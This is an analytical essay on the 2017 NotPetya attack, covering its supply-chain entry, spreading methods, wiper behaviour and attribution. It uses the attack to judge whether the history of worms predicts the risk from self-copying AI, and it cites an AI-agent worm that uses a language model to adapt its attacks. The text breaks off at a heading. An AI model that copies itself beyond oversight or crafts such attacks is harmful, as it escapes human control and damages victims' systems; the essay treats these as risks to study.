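# NotPetya: a deliberate state attack and the limits of its damage

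## What NotPetya was and the question it raises

NotPetya was a destructive, self-spreading computer program that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine on 27 June 2017. It reached its first victims through an update to M.E.Doc, a tax-accounting package with about 400,000 customers in the country. Within hours it had disabled computers at Ukrainian ministries, banks and transport companies, and at multinational firms far from Ukraine. Infected machines displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin, but paying could not recover the data. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, give the usual figure of about $10 billion for its cost and think NotPetya was perhaps the most economically damaging attack of its type.

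The attackers had been inside M.E.Doc for weeks. The security company ESET dated their backdoor, a hidden way in, to 15 May 2017 at the latest, and Cisco's Talos group found traces of it from April. They released NotPetya on the eve of Constitution Day, a public holiday when most government offices would be empty. NotPetya hit the Kyiv metro, Boryspil airport, the railways, the post office and the state savings bank, Oshchadbank, and the radiation monitoring system at the Chernobyl nuclear plant went offline. ESET estimated the next day that 80 percent of infections were in Ukraine and about 9 percent in Germany. The victims abroad included the Danish shipping group Maersk, the American drug maker Merck, FedEx's subsidiary TNT Express, the food company Mondelez, the law firm DLA Piper and a hospital group in Pittsburgh.

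On 28 June the Ukrainian government declared the attack halted. Oshchadbank was working fully again by 3 July, while TNT still had trouble with its deliveries in August. Police saw signs of a second attack, so they raided M.E.Doc's offices on 4 July and seized its servers. More than 1,500 organisations and individuals told the Ukrainian police they had been victims. Britain publicly blamed Russia in February 2018, but Russia denied responsibility. In October 2020 an American grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, the Russian military intelligence service. Researchers call the GRU unit behind the attack Sandworm.

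NotPetya got its name because analysts first mistook it for a version of Petya, an older ransomware program. Ransomware encrypts a victim's data and demands payment for the key. Analysts soon found that NotPetya worked as a wiper, destroying data or disabling machines with no working way to recover them. A company hit by ordinary ransomware can weigh the price of the key against the cost of rebuilding, but NotPetya's victims had to rebuild.

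Because it arrived through M.E.Doc, NotPetya was a supply-chain attack, one that reaches its victims through a supplier they trust, such as a software vendor. Customers' computers fetched an update from the usual server, so nobody had to fall for a suspicious email. The program then spread to other machines on the same organisation's network, a process called lateral movement. The harm to an organisation depends a good deal on what happens to its domain controllers, the servers that hold a Windows network's directory of users and machines and decide who may log in to what. A firm can do without some of its laptops for a week, but if it loses every domain controller and every copy of the directory, its staff may be unable to log in even to the machines that survived.

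NotPetya was also a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone opening or running it. Halstead and Righetti use the word more loosely, for any malicious program that spreads without the attacker having to break into each system separately. Their count therefore includes the email worms of around 2000, which needed a recipient to open an attachment. Most early outbreaks were email worms, so general claims about the history of worms depend heavily on them. Halstead and Righetti also distinguish how a worm spreads from its payload, the part that does whatever the attacker wanted done on each machine. A worm can spread widely with almost no payload. Sasser infected at least half a million computers in 2004 and did its damage only by clogging networks.

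### The explanation from missing aims

The outbreak matters outside computer security because people who worry about self-copying AI systems, and people who do not, both reason from the history of worms. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff argues more generally that because highly advanced AI has no direct precedent, forecasters do best to start with how often a class of loosely similar events has led to disaster, then adjust. The classes in his summary range from newly dominant species to defective consumer products. They do not include worms, but other writers have used worms in the same way.

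One is the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* considers "feral" AI systems, which reproduce without human supervision, and calls computer viruses their closest analogue. He writes that malware and its opponents have been in an arms race for decades without a truly catastrophic result, because defenders recognise each new threat and update their protection long before it has reached every computer. He thinks the same would probably happen with feral AI. *You Can't Just Unplug Superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a gloomier lesson from the same history: from the Morris worm of 1988 to WannaCry in 2017, unplugging machines did little because the software was already multiplying elsewhere. Both can be right, since malicious programs can be hard to get rid of without doing catastrophic harm.

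The comparison came up again in a 2026 LessWrong post on autonomous replicating agents. The post predicted that worms built on small AI models would be only slightly better than existing worms, and that stronger models would by then have made computer systems much harder to break into. A commenter who works in computer security was more worried. If an attacker "just wants to see the world burn", the commenter saw a real risk of widespread attacks with severe effects, because so many companies neglect even basic protection.

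That proviso about what the attacker wants is the germ of an objection to the whole precedent. Perhaps worms have done limited harm because hardly anyone who made one was trying to do more. Set out in full, this is the no-aims explanation:

1. Worms have spread widely for decades without causing a catastrophe.
2. The reason is that they were experiments, pranks or crimes, and neither the programs nor their makers were pursuing a destructive goal.
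3. One can therefore infer little from their record about self-copying systems that do have goals.

This three-step explanation, with AI in the conclusion, is a reconstruction from arguments that others have made. Jonathan Zittrain, a legal scholar who writes about the internet, set out most of the first two steps in Boston Review's *Protecting the Internet Without Wrecking It* (2008). He counted few truly disruptive security incidents since 1988 and gave three reasons. Hackers frowned on destruction, so most viruses carried harmless payloads; even Mydoom, which spread very fast in 2004, left data alone and was programmed to stop spreading at a set time. Professional administrators looked after most of the machines on the early network. And bad code had no business model, so people wrote it for amusement, more like graffiti than the drug trade. The point about administrators concerns defence,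 so even Zittrain's version doesn't rest on attackers' aims alone. He thought that all of these restraints had weakened by 2008, and that nothing would stop a truly malicious program from erasing hard drives or shuffling the numbers in spreadsheets.

The security researchers Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson had already tried to estimate the cost of such a malicious attack. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (2004), they imagined a well-funded opponent who wanted damage rather than glory. Their hypothetical worm corrupted files, wiped disks and overwrote the BIOS, the built-in software a computer needs to start. They speculated that it could do $50 billion or more in direct economic damage. Like Zittrain, they had human attackers in mind. Freitas-Groff comes closest to addressing systems with goals of their own, though he is not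 writing about worms. He doubts that one can judge advanced AI by other supposed threats of human extinction, because AI would be an agent and so is likely to do more damage than an accidental hazard.

The first step is fairly sound as history. According to figures collected by Halstead and Righetti, ILOVEYOU reached about 50 million systems in 2000 and Conficker about 10 million in 2008, and the world withstood both. Conficker's makers, a criminal group, had an enormous network of captured machines and the power to do harm with it. Their aims mattered, but fear of prosecution kept them from ever using the network for a significant attack.

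The second step is weaker. Halstead and Righetti examined the motives behind 17 major worms released between 1999 and 2017, using a list from the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. The makers of four clearly wanted money. Two worms, Yaha in 2003 and NotPetya, were clearly meant to damage particular targets. The makers of another four may have wanted broad destruction, and the motives for five more are unknown. If even some of those four were meant to cause broad destruction, it is too strong to say that past worms had no destructive purpose. But the evidence that they were is weak. The table of motives marks all four with a question mark, and only one of them, ILOVEYOU, damaged data on the machines it infected. A weaker claim still holds, that people who wanted havoc seldom wrote a worm that could cause much of it.

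The second step also has a rival explanation in the quality of defence, which Boudry credits. Halstead and Righetti find that major worms became much rarer after 2005, and they link this to better email filters and Microsoft's regular schedule of security fixes. A change to Windows XP's update settings in 2004 raised the share of users with current software from 5 percent to 90 percent. Better defence explains well why there were fewer outbreaks. It does less to explain why the outbreaks of 1999 to 2004 were as mild as they were, since defences were much poorer then. The no-aims explanation accounts better for those years.

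If earlier worms did limited damage because they were not made with a harmful goal, NotPetya should have done much more. It is a natural test because it is the only worm on the list of 17 that combines a clearly destructive aim with a payload that damaged data. (Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges and came to light in 2010, is not on the list, apparently because its cost was too low.) A state made NotPetya to do harm, but in other respects it was like earlier worms, with its methods of spreading fixed before release.

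The test is narrow. NotPetya served the goal of the officers who released it, and its code had no goal of its own and could not change its plans. Many people who fear self-copying AI have in mind a system that pursues its own goals and changes its plans. Future worms may also use different methods. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built one that uses a language model to devise a new attack for each machine it encounters, and it spread without human help through a closed laboratory network. Patching a fixed set of software flaws was enough to interrupt earlier worms but would not be enough against this one. We cannot tell from NotPetya what such flexibility would add.

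### What would count as bounded damage

The answer then depends on how much harm NotPetya did, and "catastrophe" is too vague a word to measure that. Bounded damage is a more usable idea, and it has three tests, which NotPetya met. First, the damage stopped growing. New infections ceased, and one firm's losses did not set off a spreading chain of failures among its customers and suppliers. Second, the damage was small relative to the economies it hit. Third, the victims repaired most of it within months. Their systems ran and their business resumed, even where some data was permanently lost.

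The second test depends on which economy one chooses. A sum that hardly registers in world output could be serious for Ukraine, which had most of the infections, and ruinous for a single company. The tests can also give different results for the same attack. A worm may circulate for years on neglected machines and cost very little, while a wiper that stops spreading within an afternoon may leave a hospital without its records. All three tests concern only the damage that occurred. That damage may stay bounded because defences held, because the attackers wanted no more, or because of luck, and only some of those reasons would apply to the next attack.

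Telling the reasons apart takes several kinds of evidence. The program's code shows what it could do and whether its makers built in any limits. Indictments, government statements and the choice of target and date help show what they wanted. Company accounts and staff recollections best show how systems failed and how long rebuilding took. The published loss totals depend on such records and on a fair amount of guesswork. Estimates of what a slightly different worm would have done, and comparisons with other attacks by the same state, help to separate restraint from luck.

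What one can conclude from NotPetya depends mostly on what the attackers intended. If they wanted as much destruction as possible and the damage was still bounded, a lack of destructive aims could hardly be the main reason worms have stayed within limits. Defenders, or something in the way networks are built, would be better explanations. If they wanted to hurt only Ukraine, much of the harm abroad was accidental, and one can infer much less about a worm whose makers had wider ambitions. The damage may also fail one of the three tests. The first step of the argument would then be in doubt, because the history of worms would already include something close to the catastrophe it is supposed to lack.

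## What the program's code shows

Security companies had copies of NotPetya within hours of its release, and over the following weeks they published most of what is known about how it works. Analysts could determine from a copy what the program did to a machine and how it searched for others to infect. The code is weaker evidence of what its makers intended, and analysts soon disagreed about that.

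### The way in through M.E.Doc

The attackers, whom ESET calls TeleBots, hid their backdoor in M.E.Doc's updates. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) examined every update that M.E.Doc had released that year and found the backdoor in at least three, dated 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The backdoor was in one of the package's ordinary components, among a large amount of legitimate code. ESET thought it very unlikely that anyone could have put it there without access to M.E.Doc's source code.

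The attackers did not control every release. Four M.E.Doc updates between 24 April and 10 May, and seven between 17 May and 21 June, did not contain the backdoor. According to ESET, the same group had already used M.E.Doc on 18 May to send out a different ransomware program, XData, but it infected few machines. ESET suspects that the attackers did not expect the clean update of 17 May, and that most customers had already installed it and so no longer had the backdoor when the ransomware arrived.

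The backdoor communicated only with M.E.Doc's official update server, so its traffic looked like a routine check for new versions. It used those checks to send back email and proxy passwords, as well as the registration numbers of the companies whose accounts were on the machine. ESET listed six orders the backdoor could receive, which let the attackers run commands, copy files off a machine, or install and start a program. One of the six exactly matched the way NotPetya first ran on the computers of M.E.Doc's customers. Someone with this access could just as well have kept spying, and ESET described the backdoor as a platform for both espionage and sabotage.

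Server logs that M.E.Doc gave to investigators from the network company Cisco show how the attackers released NotPetya. According to Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection*, someone had stolen an administrator's login, and a tool for controlling the web server remotely had been on it since 31 May. On 27 June the attackers used the login to take over the update server and pass its traffic through to a machine of their own. This left errors in the log from 09:11 UTC, just after noon in Kyiv, until 12:31. Cisco Talos saw no infections at new organisations outside those times. Microsoft separately recorded M.E.Doc's updater starting NotPetya at about 10:30 GMT, within that period. At around 12:33, after a little over three hours, the attackers ended the distribution themselves by restoring the server's original settings. That evening someone wiped the machine they had used.

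Early accounts mentioned routes of infection other than M.E.Doc. CERT-EU's *Petya-Like Malware Campaign* (2017), an advisory from the computer emergency team of the EU's institutions, judged other routes likely because some victims did not use M.E.Doc. It also passed on a report from the antivirus company Kaspersky of an infected website, but noted that nobody had given firm technical details. Cisco Talos concluded that every installation had come through M.E.Doc, and attributed the reports of infected emails to a different malicious program on some of the same machines. Talos's conclusion deserves more weight because Talos had the server logs, while CERT-EU was writing within two days of the outbreak. A company that did not use M.E.Doc could still catch NotPetya over a network link to a branch that did.

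### Stolen passwords and leaked exploits

Once NotPetya was running on a machine, it searched for passwords. Windows keeps the login details of current users in memory so that they do not have to retype them for every shared folder. NotPetya carried a tool much like Mimikatz, a well-known program for extracting those details. Microsoft found that it also took passwords saved in Windows' password store and could reuse the session of whoever was logged in. It then connected to other machines under the stolen identity, copied itself across and started the copy with PsExec or WMI, ordinary Microsoft tools that administrators use to run programs on remote computers.

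NotPetya could also spread without a password. It used EternalBlue, an attack tool that exploits a flaw in Windows file sharing. The US National Security Agency had built the tool, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked it in April 2017. WannaCry, a ransomware worm, had used it to spread around the world in May. NotPetya used a second leaked tool, EternalRomance, and chose between the two based on the target's version of Windows. The tools install a backdoor called DoublePulsar. Cisco Talos (2017) found that NotPetya's makers had changed a few bytes of the backdoor, enough to evade the scanners defenders were using to find it. Microsoft had fixed the flaws that both tools exploit on 14 March, more than three months before the attack.

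The March fix protected a company from the exploits but not from the use of stolen passwords. It repaired a mistake in the software, but patched machines still accepted a valid administrator's name and password. If a technician with rights over a whole office had signed in to an accountant's computer and left the session open, NotPetya could take the technician's login from that computer and use it on every other machine in the office, patched or unpatched. Some of those machines would hold further logins. Microsoft said that people often work from accounts with administrator rights and have sessions open on several machines at once.

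Kaspersky's *Schroedinger's Pet(ya)* (2017) warned that a single infected machine holding administrator credentials could infect every other computer on its network. In CISA's *Petya Ransomware* (2017), American government analysts judged password theft the most effective method of spreading in most cases and said NotPetya tried it first, whereas CERT-EU and Microsoft's *Update on Petya malware attacks* described it as the fallback when the exploits failed. The order makes little difference on a network where both methods worked. More importantly, patching, the remedy widely urged after WannaCry, addressed only the exploits.

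In a follow-up post, Microsoft observed that intruders and professional security testers already used all of these techniques, and that NotPetya's makers had automated them in a single program. Moving through a company with stolen passwords might take a human intruder days, but NotPetya did the same work on many machines at once.

### The limits on its spread

NotPetya searched for new computers to infect only on networks it was already in. According to Microsoft, on a workstation it tried the addresses in the local block, which holds at most 256. On a domain controller or similar server, it got a list of the network's subnets and the computers in each from the service that assigns addresses, then tried all of those computers. Infecting one well-placed server could therefore expose far more machines than infecting a desktop. Microsoft's analysis describes no scanning of the internet at large.

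CERT-EU gave almost the same account but cited Microsoft for part of it, so its report is weak confirmation. Cisco Talos is a better check because it did its own analysis. It wrote that NotPetya "does not appear to contain an external scanning component", and contrasted it with WannaCry, which had spread across the internet. Talos published this on the day of the attack and called it preliminary, but later work supports it. *On the Economic Significance of Ransomware Campaigns* (Conti, Gangwal and Ruj, 2018) also describes a program that concentrated on the local network. Reports differ slightly on which machines NotPetya could find from a workstation. Talos reported that it retrieved a list of every machine visible to Windows on the network, and Kaspersky reported that it collected the names of known servers. Either list could include computers outside the local block.

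A local network in this sense can be large and span several countries. Many multinational companies ran a single internal network across their offices, so an accounting computer in Kyiv could be on the same network as a server in another country. CERT-EU explained most of the foreign infections this way, noting that many of the affected companies had branches in Ukraine. NotPetya could spread across borders within a company's network without using the public internet.

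The program also limited how long each copy could spread. After infecting a machine, it scheduled a restart, which both Microsoft and Kaspersky put at 10 to 60 minutes later. Cisco Talos gave one hour. Microsoft's follow-up post explains much of the discrepancy. The person or process that started NotPetya could set the number of minutes it ran, and the default was 60. Spreading stopped at the restart, and the worm did not run again if the machine managed to boot. Microsoft thought this had reduced the attack's reach. However, each copy had its own deadline. A computer infected in the fiftieth minute had its own time to infect others, so an outbreak inside a large company could last well beyond an hour.

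Two smaller checks could also limit NotPetya. If it found certain Symantec antivirus programs running, it did not use the leaked exploits. It also stopped at once if a file with a particular name was already in the Windows folder. Some people called this file check a kill switch, after the one in WannaCry, where a single web address had been enough to stop copies everywhere. CERT-EU thought the comparison misleading, because someone would have had to create NotPetya's file in advance on each machine.

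### How many machines it reached

Microsoft's early figures are consistent with a program confined in this way. The company saw NotPetya on more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine and then in another 64 countries. Two days after the attack, it estimated that fewer than 20,000 machines were infected worldwide. Over 70 percent of them were in Ukraine, and most ran Windows 7. Microsoft had expected a program with so many ways of spreading to infect far more machines. It described the outbreak as less widespread than WannaCry, though many people had thought it was worse.

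These totals undercount the victims. Microsoft gathered them from security software that reports back to the company, so they would often leave out computers with a rival's antivirus program or on corporate networks that blocked such reports. NotPetya could also disable a machine before it reported anything. Maersk alone rebuilt 45,000 PCs, more than twice Microsoft's figure for the whole world, although NotPetya may not have reached all of them.

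Microsoft's figure also overcounts infections, because it covers machines that "encountered" NotPetya, and these would include machines on which Microsoft's software stopped the attack. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* reported the figure as the number of machines infected. Kaspersky's count of more than 2,000 attacks on the first day came from its own customers and has similar faults.

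The comparison with WannaCry is more reliable than either total, because Microsoft observed both outbreaks with much the same software. But NotPetya spread mostly inside organisations, where Microsoft may have seen less than it did on computers open to the internet. The number of infected machines is also a poor measure of harm, because a domain controller counts the same as a laptop.

### What it did to an infected machine

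NotPetya damaged a computer in two stages, one before the restart and one after. In the first, while Windows was still running, it encrypted files of about 65 types, including office documents, databases, email archives, backups and virtual machine disks. It generated a key for each drive, encrypted that key with the attackers' public key, and saved the result in a text file next to the ransom demand. Only the matching private key, which the attackers kept, could decrypt it. Ordinary ransomware works this way, and Kaspersky called the scheme standard and solid.

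If it had administrator rights, NotPetya also attacked the disk itself. It overwrote the master boot record, the small area at the start of a disk that a computer reads to find out how to start. After the restart, the computer ran NotPetya's code in place of Windows. A false message told the user that the machine was checking its disk for errors. Meanwhile the program encrypted the master file table, the index that records where every file is, and the ransom demand appeared when it had finished. CERT-EU advised that anyone who switched off the power during the false check might still save some files. (CERT-EU also thought that NotPetya encrypted nothing before the restart, but Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike both found that it had already encrypted files by then.)

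The damage depended on the machine. Newer computers with Secure Boot, which checks the code that runs at start-up, blocked NotPetya's replacement for that code. Their owners lost the files encrypted in the first stage but could repair the machine with an ordinary Windows disc. On computers running Kaspersky's antivirus, NotPetya destroyed the first ten sectors of the disk. This prevented the second stage, so Microsoft gave these machines a good chance of starting again after standard repairs. Where the second stage had finished, Microsoft considered recovery impossible and could only suggest searching the disk for surviving files.

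### Ransomware or wiper

NotPetya tests the no-aims explanation only if its makers wanted destruction and meant it as a wiper. If it was ransomware that went wrong, they were after money, and it belongs with the crimes that the explanation already allows for.

The main evidence that NotPetya was a wiper came from Kaspersky. On the first day, the company thought paying might have worked if the attackers' mailbox had stayed open. It reversed that view a day later in *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware*. The ransom screen showed each victim a long identification code to send to the attackers. In the original Petya, this code contained the disk key in encrypted form, so the criminals could recover the key and sell it back. NotPetya's code was a string of random characters unrelated to the key, as Microsoft and the American government analysts also found. The attackers therefore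 could not have used it to recover the key for a victim who paid.

The attackers could have built a table matching each random code to its key only if NotPetya had sent them both the code and the key. Cisco Talos found no server through which the program contacted its makers, so unless Talos missed one, the attackers lacked the table that a commenter on Kaspersky's article suggested they might have.

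In *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware*, Matt Suiche of Comae Technologies reached the same conclusion as Kaspersky with a different argument. He called the ransom demand a lure for the media and argued that the program did permanent damage to the disk. Analysts disagreed about the details of the damage. Cisco Talos wrote that NotPetya replaced the boot record without saving a copy, but CERT-EU reported that it saved one and erased the next 24 sectors. Kaspersky's argument about the code is stronger, since many machines with this kind of damage could start again after repair.

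The payment arrangements were also oddly poor. Every victim was told to pay the same bitcoin address and then write to the same email address, at the German provider Posteo. IBM called this method uncommon and easy for the provider to shut down, and Posteo closed the mailbox on the day of the attack. After that, victims could not prove payment or receive a key.

Conti and colleagues found that by December 2017 NotPetya's payment address had received 70 payments worth about $10,284, of which 33, worth $9,836, were the right size to be ransoms. WannaCry's addresses had collected about $99,500. These sums are tiny beside the damage, but they are weaker evidence of motive than they seem. Of the 33 ransoms, 27 arrived on the first day, before most victims could have heard that paying was useless. Ransomware written to make money can also earn little. KeRanger, which targeted Apple computers, collected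 only ten ransoms in 2016, worth $4,173.

By contrast, the file encryption was done properly. The makers protected each key so that only they could recover it. If they had wanted only to destroy files, they could have thrown the keys away or overwritten the files with junk data.

In July someone showed that this recovery could work. Messages posted online on 4 July offered the private key for 100 bitcoins, then worth about $250,000. The technology site Motherboard contacted the sellers in a chat room and sent them a Word document of about 200 kilobytes that ESET's Anton Cherepanov had encrypted with NotPetya. They returned it fully decrypted about two hours later. The sellers had also signed their announcement with the private key, and Cherepanov concluded that they must be the people who had released NotPetya. According to SecurityWeek's *NotPetya Decryption Key Sale*, the remaining $10,000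 or so left the ransom address at about the same time, after two small payments to the sites that carried the messages.

MalwareTech, another researcher who had analysed the program, asked why anyone uninterested in money would come back to sell a key. Suiche thought the sellers were "trolling" to confuse journalists and researchers. Their behaviour gives his view some support, since they did not respond when Motherboard sent a second file and soon closed the chat room. The single test shows that they had the key, but not that they expected anyone to buy it or could have restored a whole company.

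Distinguishing the encrypted files from the encrypted disk index resolves most of the disagreement. The private key could unlock files that NotPetya had encrypted in Windows. Bitdefender's *Presumed GoldenEye hackers surface online demanding $260,000 for decryption keys* explained that it could not unlock the disk's index, which NotPetya encrypted with a different key. The sellers' offer excluded boot disks. The disk damage also obstructed file recovery, because the protected file key was in a text file on the disk, which a victim looking at the ransom screen could no longer read. The screen showed only the random code. Suiche made this point to Motherboard, and an adviser at the security company F-Secure thought that most victims probably had damaged indexes and so could not reach their data even with the key.

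On machines where only the first stage had run, someone who bought the decryption key might have recovered some files. Cherepanov and Suiche said that bugs in the program could still make files larger than a megabyte unrecoverable. F-Secure warned that a decryption tool would have to process the files in exactly the same order as NotPetya had. Both sides were therefore partly right, because the attackers could reverse some of the file encryption but had no working way to reverse the damage to the disk.

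Researchers at CrowdStrike found a way to recover data from the disks without the key. IBM had put the odds of recovery at zero, even with the attackers' private key, because NotPetya did not store the disk key anywhere. The disk encryption mixed the data with a long stream of scrambling values, which is safe only if no part of the stream is used twice. CrowdStrike's *Decrypting NotPetya/Petya* explains that a programming mistake made NotPetya keep reusing the same four megabytes of the stream. Every Windows computer contains thousands of files whose contents are public, so the researchers could compare those contents with the encrypted versions, work out much of the stream, and apply it to the rest of the data.

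CrowdStrike's *Full Decryption of Systems Encrypted by Petya/NotPetya* reports recovering 995 of 1,000 files placed on a test disk. The method also worked on a few disks from real victims, and in all but one case it restored almost all the files that the second stage had encrypted. It was slow and often needed an expert's attention, so it was no use to a company with thousands of disabled machines. It also removed only the disk encryption, so any document that NotPetya had already encrypted in Windows would stay encrypted.

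"Wiper" is still the right word for what NotPetya did to most of its victims, because the attackers provided no working way to recover a disabled machine. But the word describes an effect, and badly made ransomware can have the same effect as a deliberate wiper.

### What the code can show about purpose

The code rules out a prank or an experiment that got out of hand. Nobody encrypts a company's databases and disables its computers by accident, and NotPetya also erased the event logs that would have helped investigators. The file types it targeted suggest that its makers had organisations in mind. Conti and colleagues mention pictures and videos among the usual targets of ransomware, since people will pay to get them back. NotPetya's list included no common picture or video formats, but it included several for virtual machines, which mostly interest IT departments.

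The random code in the ransom note is evidence that the makers meant to destroy the data for good only if they made it random deliberately. They had started from Petya, in which the code worked. Malwarebytes' *EternalPetya and the lost Salsa20 key* (2017) reported that they had changed little in the part that encrypts the disk and had put new logic around it. Microsoft noticed that a block of data which the original Petya stored on the disk was now empty. The makers may have left out this working part of the program because they had no use for it, or they may have broken it while adapting someone else's software. An accident is plausible because the new parts contained other mistakes. Microsoft found one in the code that damaged the start of the Windows partition, and could not see what that code was for. The errors that helped CrowdStrike are not evidence of carelessness by NotPetya's makers,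 because NotPetya inherited them from Petya.

The quality of the rest of the operation is evidence against mere carelessness. The same attackers had hidden a backdoor in another company's software, kept it secret for over two months and disguised its traffic as routine update checks. It would be strange for people that skilled to collect their money through a single mailbox that any provider would close within hours. This is a good reason to think they did not care about the money, but it is a judgement about people that the encryption routine alone would not support. Virus Bulletin's *48 hours after initial reports, many mysteries remain* (2017) accepted that the broken decryption could be intentional, but warned against confirmation bias among those who had already decided who would want to do this to Ukraine.

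The properly protected file keys do not settle whether NotPetya was real ransomware either. A criminal would have protected them, but so would someone who wanted NotPetya to pass for ransomware, since security companies around the world were going to analyze its code.

The code shows even less about whom the attackers wanted to hurt. Neither Microsoft nor Cisco Talos describes any test of which country a machine was in, and a copy that reached an office in Copenhagen behaved as it would have in Kyiv. The connection with Ukraine came from the delivery, because people use M.E.Doc to file Ukrainian taxes. One simple explanation for the lack of internet scanning is that NotPetya relied heavily on stolen passwords, and one company's passwords are no use on a stranger's network. But that would not explain why the makers left internet scanning out of the EternalBlue part, which needs no password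 and had spread that way in WannaCry. They may have wanted to limit the spread, perhaps to keep the damage in Ukraine, or they may have thought that M.E.Doc already gave them enough victims.

MITRE's *NotPetya* (2019, revised 2025), an entry in a standard catalogue of attack methods, says flatly that the attackers never intended the data to be recoverable. The code makes that likely, but being as sure as MITRE also requires knowing who released NotPetya and what else they had done in Ukraine.

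## What the attackers wanted

The attackers built NotPetya to disable organisations' computers, but analysts could not tell from the code who the attackers worked for or whether the attackers cared which countries it reached. The evidence on both points comes from how the attackers prepared the release and from governments, which have published their conclusions but less of the proof behind them.

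### Who released it

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia well before any Western government did (Fortune, 2018). NATO's cyber defence centre reasoned by elimination. In a statement quoted by TechYes, it argued that the operation was too complex and expensive for independent hackers who wanted practice, and that criminals were unlikely because the ransom would probably not even cover their costs. This reasoning pointed to a state but did not identify which one. ESET connected NotPetya with earlier attacks on Ukraine by the group it calls TeleBots. Such comparisons can show that the same people carried out several attacks, but not who employs them. Many private experts had nevertheless publicly named Russia before February 2018 (Insurance Journal, 2018).

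Britain did so on 15 February. According to the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, the country's National Cyber Security Centre assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible. Ministers concluded from this assessment and "the broader context" that the Kremlin was also responsible. The only reason the centre gave, in a release carried in WiredGov's *Russian military ‘almost certainly’ responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack*, was that it had seen signs of careful planning, research and technical skill. Those signs fit any capable attacker, so the centre's confidence presumably rested on secret intelligence.

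The White House followed within hours. Its statement, printed in Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018), described NotPetya as part of a Kremlin effort to destabilise Ukraine but gave no evidence. Russia rejected the accusation. In TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018), the embassy in London said Britain had no evidence for its claim, and the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called it "groundless". The embassy added that Britain had never replied to an offer Russia made in December to hold expert talks on cybersecurity. Britain had indeed published no proof, but governments often keep such evidence secret to protect their sources, and the embassy did not suggest another culprit.

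In October 2020, a grand jury in Pittsburgh charged six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) accuses Yuriy Andrienko, Sergey Detistov, Pavel Frolov and Petr Pliskin, who led a development team, of writing parts of NotPetya. Frolov and others allegedly programmed it to use the leaked exploits when its other methods failed. Detistov and others allegedly wrote the instructions that restarted the machine and deleted its logs. The indictment mainly accuses the other two officers, Anatoliy Kovalev and Artem Ochichenko, of sending deceptive emails in other operations.

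An indictment sets out allegations without the evidence for them, and a grand jury hears only the prosecution's side. Still, prosecutors describe what particular officers looked up online and when, which suggests investigators had seen records of their accounts. The department's press release, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), acknowledges help from Google, Facebook, Twitter, Cisco, Ukrainian authorities and British intelligence. Outsiders can check a few details, such as the prosecutors' claim that the attackers distributed NotPetya from 12:14 to 15:31 Moscow time. Those times match errors that Cisco Talos found in M.E.Doc's server logs. Talos helped the investigators, however, so the match is not independent confirmation, and the logs do not show who the attackers were. Prosecutors also seem to be wrong that the attackers could not have decrypted files even for victims who paid,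 because the people selling the private key in July 2017 decrypted one for Motherboard.

No court has tried the charges, and the law presumes the six men innocent. The Washington Times (2020) reported that they were believed to be in Russia and would probably never face an American court, so defence lawyers are unlikely to challenge the evidence. The indictment's account of NotPetya names nobody senior to Pliskin and describes no order to attack. Officers in the unit may also have acted privately at times. Prosecutors say that Kovalev sent phishing emails for what looked like personal profit, some to Russian property companies and car dealers. But a private venture is a poor explanation for NotPetya, which several officers allegedly prepared over months and which earned almost nothing. By far the best explanation of the evidence is that the Russian military released it, though the account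 of what each of the four men did rests on the prosecutors' word.

### Signs of a plan against Ukraine

The date is the best-known clue to the attackers' purpose, but a fairly weak one. They released NotPetya around midday on 27 June, the day before Constitution Day, which marks the adoption of Ukraine's constitution in 1996. Prosecutors mistakenly describe the holiday as commemorating Ukraine's departure from the Soviet Union, but an attack timed to either anniversary could be an insult. The timing also had a practical advantage, because computers were on at midday on a working day and few people would be at work the next day to repair them. The attackers may also simply have been in a hurry. They had put a new backdoor into M.E.Doc less than a week earlier, and a clean update in May had probably spoiled their attempt to spread XData, so they had good reason to act before the next update.

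Their choice of M.E.Doc is stronger evidence. Tax software for a single country is an odd choice for someone who wants ransoms, since richer victims live elsewhere, and an even odder one for someone who wants havoc worldwide. It is an obvious choice for an attack on Ukraine's economy. The British government named finance, energy and government as the primary targets, but a small family firm that filed its taxes with M.E.Doc was as exposed as a bank. The attackers seem to have been after Ukrainian organisations in general.

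The attackers also tried to find out whose computers they were in. ESET had found that the backdoor sent back company registration numbers. These were EDRPOU codes, which resemble American tax numbers and which every organisation doing business in Ukraine has. According to the indictment, the April update also sent the name of the logged-in user. M.E.Doc's server hosted a website for checking electronic signatures, where entering a code brought up the company's name. Prosecutors say that the attackers used this site to identify some of the organisations that had downloaded the backdoor, and that Andrienko, Pliskin and Frolov had been studying the codes since April.

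With a list like that, the attackers could distinguish between a ministry, a bakery and the local subsidiary of a foreign company. They could have used it to choose whom to spy on or spare, but neither ESET nor the prosecutors describe them using it to decide who received NotPetya. On 27 June, according to the indictment, the malware went to the computers that requested an update from M.E.Doc's server. The codes are therefore good evidence of what the attackers could know about their victims, but not that they selected them one by one. The attackers also could not have learned from a code how a subsidiary's network was connected to its head office.

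The code could not settle whether the ransom demand was a disguise, but the unit's use of false identities before and after NotPetya makes that easier to believe. In December 2016, prosecutors say, the same unit attacked Ukraine's finance ministry and treasury with KillDisk, a program that overwrote files and could display the mask of "fsociety", the hackers in the television series *Mr. Robot*. Frolov allegedly worked on both that attack and NotPetya. In 2018 the unit attacked the Winter Olympics with code that imitated the work of North Korean hackers.

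### Why it spread abroad

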